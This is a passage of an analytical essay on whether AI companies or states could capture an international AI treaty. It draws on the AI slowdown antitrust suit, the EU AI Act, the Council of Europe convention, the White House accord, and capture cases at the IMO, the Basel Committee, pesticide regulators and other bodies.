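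The plaintiffs object to AI companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down alone, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They do not deny that AI may need to slow down for safety, and they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an exemption. Lobbying for a treaty would therefore fall outside their complaint, even if the treaty imposed the same slowdown.

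Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, then offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. A company can already describe a planned collaboration and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to object. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the two agencies under President Biden, agreed with Trump administration officials that existing law was enough.

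Guidance would give the companies less protection than Amodei wanted. It describes how an agency plans to enforce the law, and judges may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by July 2026. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation even when it is unfounded.

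By early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If that description is accurate, the request had grown since Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller technology companies also doubted whether a waiver would do anything except strengthen the largest developers.

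In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to the question. Nearly all rejected a congressional exemption from antitrust law, and most wanted guidance from the agencies, which suggests that the agencies had not yet issued any. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a professional society had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful.

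On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and lists the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Legislation would address Gomez's complaint better than a waiver, because elected politicians would write the rules. It would not satisfy Ferguson, who also distrusts the companies' requests for regulation.

### Concern or self-interest?

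Ferguson's charge fits some limits better than others. A fixed compliance cost falls hardest on small firms, but a cap near the frontier would stop Anthropic and OpenAI long before Cohere, just as it would stop leading states before followers. The leaders would lose whatever their next models might have earned, but they would save much of the money they now spend keeping up with each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race, has just had two profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could hurt the growth Anthropic is promising investors, or it could preserve the company's lead at a convenient time. Nobody can say which effect would be larger without knowing the treaty's terms.

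Outsiders may also be unable to tell sincere support for a treaty from self-interested support. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. A company that believes this has a safety reason to stay ahead of its competitors, so it would support many of the same clauses as a company that only wanted their customers. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still does not want him to set the pace. That seems right, because a sincere company can capture a treaty too. If Anthropic persuaded negotiators to exempt its own models against expert advice, its good intentions would not make the exemption safer.

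The accusers have interests as well. Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, R Street opposes most of the proposed regulation, and Ferguson serves a president who has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, describes how companies allege regulatory capture to defeat rules they dislike. Amodei complains that Anthropic has faced the same accusation for supporting regulation. The charge may still be true, since a competitor is often the first to notice a favour. But rejecting a treaty for fear of capture would also suit companies that want to train larger models without limits.

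The best evidence of a company's motives would come from its response to clauses where safety and profit conflict. A company worried mainly about safety should accept a threshold that blocks its own next model, if independent experts recommend one. It should also accept compliance costs that rise with a developer's size, and tests for models already on sale as well as new ones. A company that supported a treaty only when these terms were missing would look more like it was seeking a commercial advantage.

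The motives behind some positions will be hard to judge. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption, in which national AI rules would override state ones. This could be a sign of sincerity, because it leaves states free to be stricter with Anthropic. But separate rules in fifty states would also raise every developer's fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily.

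A company's past behaviour gives a little evidence of its motives. Felstead records that Anthropic asked the American government for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, so it did not invent the legal problem just before its share sale. But that was a much smaller request than a joint limit on progress. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, replies that it sometimes does the right thing when this hurts its interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A company's refusal to slow down alone is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems, because in the earlier example a company that slowed down alone would lose $5 billion whatever its motives.

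Internal documents would be more revealing than any of this. If the California lawsuit survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand them, they could show whether executives expected a slowdown to prevent accidents, drive out competitors or both. Share prices might also provide evidence once more developers are publicly traded. If news of a proposed limit raised the value of the largest companies and lowered that of smaller ones, this would suggest that investors expected the limit to protect incumbents, though the large companies' shares might also rise because investors thought a disaster had become less likely.

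## How have AI companies shaped the rules made so far?

AI companies have had several years to influence rules in Washington, Brussels and Strasbourg. None of these rules caps the computation a developer may use, so the companies had less at stake than they would in negotiations over a treaty like MIRI's. But their behaviour is the closest thing to direct evidence of what they would do in such negotiations.

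### What policy experts noticed

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies might influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most for AI.

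| Mechanism | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) | 13 |
| Academic capture (funding or employing researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or choosing flattering ones) | 9 |
| Status (officials' deference to engineers and famous executives) | 7 |
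| Media capture | 7 |
| Revolving door; group identity; relationship networks; capture of private regulators, such as auditors; public relations | 3 to 6 each |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

A company can set the agenda without asking for any particular rule. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. The interviewees also worried that the companies' voluntary safety policies would become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue about technical details, which they knew better than officials did.

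Only three interviewees said companies might use AI policy against their competitors, and two of them played this down. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to care about keeping rivals out. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is less convincing now that Anthropic is making a profit.

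Wei and colleagues also note that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less keen in private. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which technology companies accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. If that holds for treaties, a chief executive's support for "an agreement" is little evidence that the company would support a specific text.

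Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They would have struggled to agree on what capture would look like, because they named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Wei's team found people partly through referrals and gave them the list of mechanisms, so the ranking in the table might have been different with another group and another list. The interviews also don't show that lobbying changed anything, only that experts named it as important.

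### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in press reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on other firms, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They searched for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection that researchers had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final talks on the European Union's AI Act.

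They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. But the results differed greatly between the two sets of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection and 3% of the Reuters reports. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the industry it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The first set probably overstates how common these practices are, because the researchers had saved articles about capture. The Reuters set may understate it, because reporters seldom learn of private meetings.

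Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had no mechanism in common. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label that either of them still thought unsupported. This procedure is reasonable, but another pair of readers could have reached quite a different total.

The list also includes evasion of the law, which is not capture in the sense used here. Evasion was the most common category outside public debate, and mostly meant ignoring or misreading existing rules on privacy, copyright, labour and competition.

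Birhane and colleagues want people who make AI rules to declare their conflicts of interest, and want conferences and journals to require the same of researchers who study AI's effects on society. They also endorse proposals from tobacco control for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. Their own data give these measures some support, since four of the ten revolving-door cases they found involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office.

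### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose a company meets a minister twenty times, and the minister then weakens a rule. The company may have changed the minister's mind, but the minister may instead have granted the meetings because they already agreed with the company, or weakened the rule to help a sluggish economy. Interviews and press reports can show that the meetings took place, but not what the minister would have done without them. Birhane and colleagues accept this and do not claim that any mechanism changed a rule.

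*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of who supplies American regulators with evidence. The researchers used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, public bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, a theory that only one of Wei's interviewees had mentioned.

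But public comments are only one channel, and a company with access to senior officials may not need them. The number of citations also doesn't show whose advice officials followed. Tran and colleagues review earlier studies that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

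### The EU's AI Act

The best-documented case of a company seeking a specific favour involves the EU's AI Act. Mistral, a French start-up, released some of its models openly, so anyone could download and modify them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder and adviser. Two of Wei's interviewees mentioned his lobbying for a provision in the Act that would have exempted Mistral. One also recalled companies pressing for a broad exemption for open models, and for a higher compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

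In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final law kept binding duties but lightened them for open models, except those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but may still train its model.

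Mistral therefore got some of what it wanted. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, three scholars of technology and regulation, call this partial capture. But the French government also wanted a national AI champion and might have taken the same position even if Cédric O had never joined the company. When a government and a company want the same thing, their public positions cannot show which persuaded the other.

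The companies had access to policymakers. According to another of Wei's interviewees, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Other groups also have reasons to lobby. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, lawyers, health care and media companies among the established interests that AI may threaten.

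Companies kept up the pressure after the law passed. The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which officials and outside experts drafted with industry taking part. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Meta still refused to sign the final version. Comparing successive drafts provides better evidence than counting meetings because it shows what changed and when, though not who was responsible.

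The United States has also shown how easily a government can change a compute limit. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and models to most of the world. Within four months it said it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

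Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that this was possible because officials had never defined the harm they were trying to prevent, so nobody had to produce evidence that the danger had receded, and the discussion became a negotiation about business. Nvidia had publicly attacked the January rule, but a new president took office a week after the rule came out, so the change of government explains the reversal at least as well as Nvidia's lobbying does.

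### Playing countries against one another

Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tighten enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the market. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. These decisions also let European voters see what they might lose access to under strict rules.

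Competition between countries makes companies' threats to relocate more effective. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries would each gain 6 from regulating AI, but if only one does so, investment worth 8 moves to the other. If both regulate, each gets 6, but a country that regulates alone gets −2 while the other gets 8. Each does better by not regulating, whatever the other does, so neither regulates and both get nothing. This can happen without any company moving, as long as both governments believe the companies would.

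A treaty could solve this problem by committing both countries to regulate. It is one of four outcomes that Lancieri and colleagues distinguish.

| Outcome | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Make their own rules and tolerate some evasion | Adapt to each market and exploit some of the gaps |
| International harmonisation | Agree on common rules or recognise one another's | Follow one set of rules |
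| Unilateral imposition | One large market sets strict rules | Follow those rules everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers |
| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Build separate products or leave some markets |

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), an academic article, predicts fragmentation in areas that governments consider strategic, such as computing infrastructure, and cooperation where countries benefit from it. It suggests that any common rules would come from clubs of countries with similar interests. The article relies on examples rather than a statistical test. One example is Ireland's privacy regulator, which the article says technology companies captured to block enforcement of EU law.

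They also warn that companies might harmonise the rules themselves, at a low standard. A treaty would stop companies from moving to the most permissive country, but would give them a reason to focus their lobbying on a single text.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the nearest thing to a binding AI treaty. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, and is also responsible for the human-rights convention that Moravcsik studied. The new convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful those systems may be.

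Governments spent two years on the text of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists the participants as the 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, along with civil-society groups and academics. Industry representatives also attended as observers. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported in early 2023 that the United States had got the detailed drafting moved to a group open only to prospective parties. Outside groups could still comment, but they did not attend the meetings where governments settled the wording.

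The main dispute was over whether to cover private companies. An early draft applied to AI systems developed by public bodies and by companies. The United States wanted to confine the obligations to public bodies and let each country decide whether to extend them to companies. Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan reportedly supported the US position. The European Commission resisted, and dozens of civil-society groups signed an open letter against the change.

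The final text is a compromise. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, as sud.ua reported in *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. They must also "address" the risks from all other companies, but each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and can change its choice later. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the flexibility the convention gives states, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

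Governments also made exceptions for themselves. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the convention altogether. Similar exemptions in a treaty on frontier AI would leave out military and intelligence laboratories, which are among the places inspectors would most want to examine.

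The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention in May 2024. Eunews (2024) lists the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU among the ten first signatories that September. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The European Parliament approved the EU's membership by 455 votes to 101, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records signatures up to June 2026 but gives no date of entry into force, even for the EU. The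 United States looks unlikely to ratify the convention, given Trump's hostility to international regulation.

The case that states captured the convention is fairly strong. Its stated purpose covers the whole life of AI systems, most of which private companies build, so the public interest, as the parties defined it, required firm duties for companies. The early draft included those duties, but the final text left them to each country's choice. The United States, which the treaty would bind, openly pushed for the change and had enough influence to secure it.

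The Commission might reply that a treaty without the United States would have achieved less, and that the concession at least prevented a complete exemption. That argument was sensible in 2024, but the United States has not yet ratified the convention, and the weaker terms are available to everyone else too. This looks like weak capture by states, because the convention still places real duties on governments that ratify it.

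Capture by companies is not proven. American AI developers benefited from looser terms, but there is no public evidence that they asked for them. American governments also have their own reasons to resist treaties that dictate domestic law. The national-security clause is also weak evidence of capture, because few governments opposed it. EU members had already secured a similar exemption in the AI Act.

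The Council of Europe has since signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft, reported on 7 October in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026). The Council says the agreement is meant to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). It came more than two years after ministers adopted the convention, so it cannot explain the convention's wording. It could matter later, because the Council's staff will support the conference of parties that oversees the convention.

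### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". Nautilus names the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but does not say who drafted the accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves open whether Congress should later turn its steps into law.

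Much of this was not new. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI had promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which arguably goes further than an audit. For the other signatories, the main addition may be the auditor, if they choose one willing to criticise them.

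Critics of the accord focused on its wording. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that companies could define safety on their own terms and would face no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, pointed out that the accord neither defined "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor provided a way to measure them. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies would decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, noted that the accord did not mention slowing down, which several signatories had endorsed two weeks earlier.

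Trump defended the accord as "morally binding". A better argument is that it covers six powerful companies at once without waiting for Congress, and that regular audits would give legislators something to build on. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a company's broken public promise as deception, but it would struggle to prove that a company lacked "robust" controls when nobody has defined the word.

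One reasonable standard for judging the accord is the law Amodei had just asked for, which would require transparency and outside audits from every leading American developer. The accord falls well short of that, in a way that suits most companies, but there is no evidence that the companies brought this about. Trump, who dismisses the danger, needed no lobbying to prefer a voluntary deal, and at least one signatory had publicly asked for more. Capture is therefore unproven. Correspondence showing that the companies offered the accord to head off legislation would change that conclusion, as would an early draft with stricter terms that they had removed.

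## Have the bodies that run other treaties been captured?

AI rules are too new to show what companies and governments do to a regulator over several decades. Older international bodies provide better evidence, though none regulates anything much like AI. Not all of the evidence is about treaties, since bank regulators agreed the Basel rules among themselves and the best data on pesticides come from the United States.

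Several famous examples of alleged capture meet only part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a benchmark for the public interest, a shift away from it, and evidence that the regulated party caused the shift.

### Company employees on state delegations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. Each member state has one vote, but governments choose their own delegates and may send company employees. The anti-corruption group Transparency International (2018) found that eight of the Marshall Islands' twelve representatives at a July 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee worked for the private firm that runs the country's ship registry. Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a multinational with large shipping interests. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) reports that business interests partly represented 31%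 of the countries at the meeting. According to DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks 'Captured' by Industry* (2017), the company Cosco regularly advises China's delegation.

Five countries, including the Marshall Islands, register ships for owners anywhere, and their registries together hold 52% of the world's fleet. They also supplied 43.5% of the money that members paid to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), according to Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change*. An IMO convention typically takes effect only once countries with a set share of the world's tonnage have ratified it, so these five have extra influence over whether it does. Industry can also take part through trade associations, which sent 312 people to the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees, while civil-society groups sent 64.

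In 1997, the Kyoto Protocol gave the International Maritime Organization the job of cutting shipping emissions, but its members took until 2016 to agree even on a timetable for a strategy. InfluenceMap considers the evidence of capture conclusive. It says the main shipping trade associations wanted to delay any climate rules until 2023 and accept only voluntary ones after that.

The delay suited shipowners, but they may not have caused it. Rich and developing countries were also arguing over whether climate rules should apply equally to every ship. And the registry's staff did not fully control the Marshall Islands' policy, since the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, came to London in 2015 to ask for a target for shipping emissions. According to Ships & Ports, the IMO's head replied to InfluenceMap that the make-up of delegations was "entirely a matter for the countries themselves", which was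 the rule people were complaining about. Shipping companies plainly had an unusual opportunity to capture the IMO, but the evidence that they caused the delay is weaker.

### The states that blocked the shipping deal

The case against states is stronger. In April 2025 IMO members approved a "net-zero framework", under which ships that missed their targets for cleaner fuel would pay into a fund. Prehn (2025) explains in a dissertation on the IMO that a majority of members can bring in rules that apply even to the ships of countries that voted against them. So the United States could not escape the framework merely by refusing to agree.

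On 10 October 2025 the US State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for the International Maritime Organization's proposed global carbon tax, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. The possible measures included closing American ports to those countries' ships, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials, gCaptain reported. The organization's members then postponed the vote.

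By May 2026 the industry's position had changed. The International Chamber of Shipping, which InfluenceMap had accused of leading the resistance, wanted governments to adopt a comprehensive framework as soon as possible, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026), but governments still could not agree on one.

In early December, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The new text replaces two sets of targets with one, at least at first, without specifying what the targets would be. It would also let companies invest in green shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option.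 The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most members had backed the original design and a handful prevented its adoption.

The framework that members approved in 2025 is a reasonable benchmark for the public interest. The new text moves away from it towards what oil producers wanted, and the threats came just before the postponement. This looks like capture by states, but that judgement is provisional because members have not adopted the new text. American officials called the framework an unsanctioned global tax, and any country may reject a tax, but threatening other countries' officials was an attempt to control their votes too.

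### Banks that measured their own risks

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Capital costs banks more than borrowing, so they prefer to hold less of it. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, decided that large banks should hold capital worth 8% of their assets, with safer assets counting for less. When it began revising these rules a decade later, it promised to keep at least as much capital in the system, treat banks more equally and cover risks more fully. Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that the new rules, Basel II, achieved none of these aims.

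The crucial change let the largest banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The Committee's 2006 impact study found that this would cut their required capital by up to 26.7%, while banks using the standard method would need 1.7% more. The Committee also relaxed its rules on securitised loans, which are bundles of debts sold as investments. Its 1999 draft counted the best-rated ones at 20% of their value. The final text of 2004 counted them at only 7% for banks with their own models. For $1 billion of these assets, required capital fell from $16 million to $5.6 million at a bank using its own models, but stayed at $16 million at a smaller bank using the standard method.

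Large banks worked through the Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby that a former chairman of the Basel Committee had helped to found. Its managing director was a close friend of the Committee chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. The lobby set up a group to advise on the new rules before negotiations started. Regulators were sceptical of the banks' models at first, and economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles" to using them. By the middle of 2000, every member of the Committee supported their use. Smaller banks learned of this from a draft published in 2001, when changing the plan would have been expensive for regulators and for the banks that had already invested in new systems.

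Lall thinks that arriving first matters most when nobody at home can reject the result in practice. Legislatures usually had to endorse the Committee's agreements, but few legislators could follow the technical detail. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if a legislature ratified the main text and left the compute thresholds to experts.

Basel II meets all three parts of the test for capture, and it is probably the best-documented case of capture by firms. The Committee's own aims provide the benchmark, and successive drafts show the shift away from them. As for the cause, a former Committee member told Lall that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks" and that the industry had persuaded the Committee to ask for too little capital against assets that banks trade.

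Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations using archives and interviews and reached a milder conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access, but that access did not always give them influence, and the influence they had sometimes made the rules stricter. This is evidence against the idea that banks controlled the Committee, though they may still have obtained particular favours.

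Leaked records give a rare view of how regulators on the Basel Committee voted. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares the positions that regulators from five countries took on Basel II and its successor with those of their countries' largest banks. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where their combined market share was larger. The Committee decides unanimously, and 11 of the 30 proposals in the study were diluted or delayed.

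Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators' support for large banks did not depend on how important the banks were to the national economy, and that it was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks. They admit that they can't fully separate capture from concern that a large bank's failure would damage the whole country. Lall had argued that Basel II favoured large banks whatever their nationality, but the leaked votes suggest that regulators also defended their own countries' banks. An AI treaty's technical body could have both problems, with American and Chinese experts each defending their own developers while agreeing on terms that suited large developers in general.

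### Companies that turn against their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent on it and been its only seller. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, explains that such a ban can benefit the original seller once the patent has expired and cheap copies have appeared. Suppose a company still earns $5 million a year from an old pesticide, and a ban would move enough farmers to its newer, patented product to earn it another $30 million a year. The ban would then raise the company's earnings by $25 million a year.

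Perlman studied changes between 1996 and 2015 in how much pesticide residue American rules allow on food. Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also petitioned for stricter limits on their own less profitable products, and may have supplied or withheld safety data to get the results they wanted.

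The same thing has happened internationally. Perlman's *Regulating Risk* (2023) finds that the international standard-setter for pesticide residues has put heavier restrictions on cheaper products, often because nobody has supplied evidence about them rather than because the evidence shows harm. Developing countries and makers of generic pesticides have tried to remove these restrictions, but companies that develop new pesticides have blocked their attempts. A review of the book, *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk* (2024), recounts Argentina's 2007 complaint that wealthier countries' residue rules hurt farmers who could not afford newer products.

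The American evidence passes the test fairly well, since the petitions show what companies asked for and the statistics compare the results with a measure of safety. The international evidence is less direct, but *Regulating Risk* argues that the stricter limits conflict with the standard-setters' stated mission. Some of the older pesticides may have been more dangerous, in which case the public gained something and the capture was weak. An AI developer could copy the strategy by ending tests of its older models, which others had learned to imitate cheaply, and then supporting a treaty rule against any model without recent tests.

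### The bioweapons inspections that never began

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites, including commercial laboratories, and accept visits to them. American drug companies feared that inspectors would expose their trade secrets. Their trade association opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only where there was evidence of a violation. The American negotiators shared many of these concerns, and the final draft allowed only a few short visits and let the host decide what the visitors could see.

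In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected even that, saying the protocol would do little to catch cheats while putting national security and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspections.

The companies clearly wanted weaker inspections and probably helped to bring them about, but it is much less clear that they caused the protocol to collapse. The government had its own secrets to protect, including research into defences against germ weapons, which the New York Times revealed that September. The administration was also abandoning other treaties, such as Kyoto, in which drug companies had no stake. And some arms control specialists thought the draft was too weak to be worth having, so people disagree even about which outcome would have served the public interest. The case meets the test for capture on the weakening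 of the visits, but not on the collapse of the protocol.

A few years earlier, by contrast, the American chemical industry had helped to work out inspection procedures for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Chemical companies had trade secrets too, but the convention restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the companies would have lost exports if the United States had not joined. AI developers have even more valuable secrets. Amodei has already offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, though it is easier for a company to accept evaluators it has invited than inspectors from a rival state.

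### Buying votes

States can also pay other states for their votes. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years, so researchers can compare the aid a country receives during its term with what it receives before and after. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the Council, and aid from the UN rose by 8%. The increase in American aid was about $16 million a year for a typical country, and about $45 million in years when the Council dealt with major events.

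Aid rose when countries won their seats and fell when they left, so the United States was probably paying for something connected with the seat rather than rewarding its friends. The study doesn't show how many votes the money changed, and some recipients would surely have voted with the United States anyway. It is therefore good evidence that the United States tried to buy influence, but not that the Council's decisions changed. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland later found that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also attached about 30% fewer conditions to its loans to countries on the Council.

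The evidence on the International Whaling Commission is more disputed. The Commission banned commercial whaling in 1982. Over the following decades, several small Caribbean, Pacific and West African states joined it, received Japanese aid and voted with Japan for a return to whaling. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official told Australian radio that Japan had no military power to use, so it relied on diplomacy and aid to win support. Japan's government denied buying votes.

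Small fishing nations may also have agreed with Japan that people should be free to use the sea's resources, and Japan gives fisheries aid to many countries, so a correlation between aid and votes is weak evidence that Japan bought the votes. Opponents of whaling had also recruited new members before the 1982 vote on the ban. Japan did not get the ban lifted, because that needs a three-quarters majority. The pro-whaling side won a symbolic declaration by one vote in 2006, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

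How easily a state could buy votes under an AI treaty depends on the treaty's voting rules. MIRI's proposed council would have only two members, so there would be no small states to pay. The council in the draft from the If Anyone Builds It website would have ten elected members and decide mostly by majority, so a great power could try to buy the votes it lacked with aid or access to chips.

### Overriding the rules informally

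A powerful state may not need votes to control an international organisation. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that these organisations run on two sets of rules. The formal rules govern ordinary business and give weaker states a real say. The informal rules let the leading power take over when its urgent interests are at stake. Weaker states tolerate this because the organisation is worth little to them without the leading power, which could leave. The leading power limits itself to exceptional cases because the others could leave too.

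Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a weaker state, being outside is worth 4, and the state loses 30 each time the leading power overrides the rules. If that happens one year in five, membership is worth an average of 10 − 30/5 = 4 a year, the same as being outside, so the state will stay as long as overrides are no more frequent than that.

Stone's main evidence comes from the IMF. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes, enough to veto the largest constitutional changes but far too few to approve a loan on its own. Yet in 1995, at Washington's urging, the Fund quickly lent Mexico $17.8 billion, then a record. Several European directors abstained to protest how the decision was made. The Fund has also tended to be more lenient towards countries that matter to the United States.

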